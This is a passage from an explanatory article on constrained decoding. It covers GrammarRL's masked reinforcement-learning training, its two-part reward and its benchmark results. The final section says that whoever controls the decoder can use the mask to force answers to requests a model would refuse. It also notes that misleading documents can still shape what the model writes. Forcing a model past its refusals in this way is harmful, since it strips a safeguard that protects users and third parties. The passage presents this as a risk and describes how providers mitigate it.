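GPT-4o scored 61.1% without this training. The 8B model also improved on tool calls, from 24.1% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on school mathematics in JSON fell from 95.9% to 90.9%. With XGrammar enforcing the schemas, the untrained 8B model scored only 7.65%, mainly because XGrammar rejected most of the schemas as unsupported. The comparison shows that training can cover schemas an engine can't handle, but not that training is better than a working mask. A fifth of the trained model's outputs were still wrong.

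GrammarRL keeps the mask on, both in training and afterwards, so every finished output is valid and the reward can concentrate on meaning. It needs no correct answers to learn from. For each input, the model writes three outputs by sampling and one by beam search, all under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output $y$ for an input $x$ with the reward

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{R_{\text{direct}}}{\sigma_{\text{direct}}} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{R_{\text{reverse}}}{\sigma_{\text{reverse}}}$$

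Here $R_{\text{direct}}$ is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input, and $R_{\text{reverse}}$ is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output. Each is divided by its typical spread $\sigma$ so that neither dominates. Training makes an output more likely if it scores above the average of the other three and less likely if it scores below. Another term keeps the model close to the original.

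The direct reward alone tends to favour outputs that would suit almost any input. The reverse reward corrects this by favouring outputs from which the original model could reconstruct the input. Tuccio and colleagues compute both from the unmasked probabilities, because rescaling can make a token look likely even if the model gave it almost no probability.

In the tests, three Llama models translated English into gloss (a written notation for sign language), sorted scientific abstracts by topic, and looked for names in news text. The scores are out of 100, and all the methods used the mask.

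| Task | Model | Greedy, untrained | Beam search, untrained | Greedy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Topics | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Training improved greedy decoding in all nine cases, by 9.8 points on average. It also beat beam search, which generates about three times as much text per request, on everything except names. Neither reward was reliable alone. With only the reverse reward, the 8B model's score on names fell to 59.7, well below where it started.

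The main drawback of GrammarRL is that a new grammar requires new training, whereas a mask can change with each request. GrammarRL therefore suits a service that uses one format millions of times better than an agent whose tools keep changing. Its reward also measures whether an output is plausible and informative according to the original model, so it can't correct that model's factual errors.

### Who controls the decoder

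Whoever runs the decoder sets the constraint. The mask acts after the model has computed its scores, so the model can't output a blocked token, however high its score. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set their own constraints, but customers of a closed model can use only those the provider offers, such as the subset of JSON Schema that OpenAI supports.

A prompt instruction sits in the same input as the user's messages and any documents the model reads, any of which can contradict it. No text in the prompt can change a decoding mask, although a misleading document can still affect the values the model writes inside the permitted format.

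Someone who controls the decoder can misuse it to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A provider can preserve the model's ability to refuse by exempting refusals from the constraint. OpenAI does this, and in its guide it tells developers to expect replies that don't match their schema as a result.
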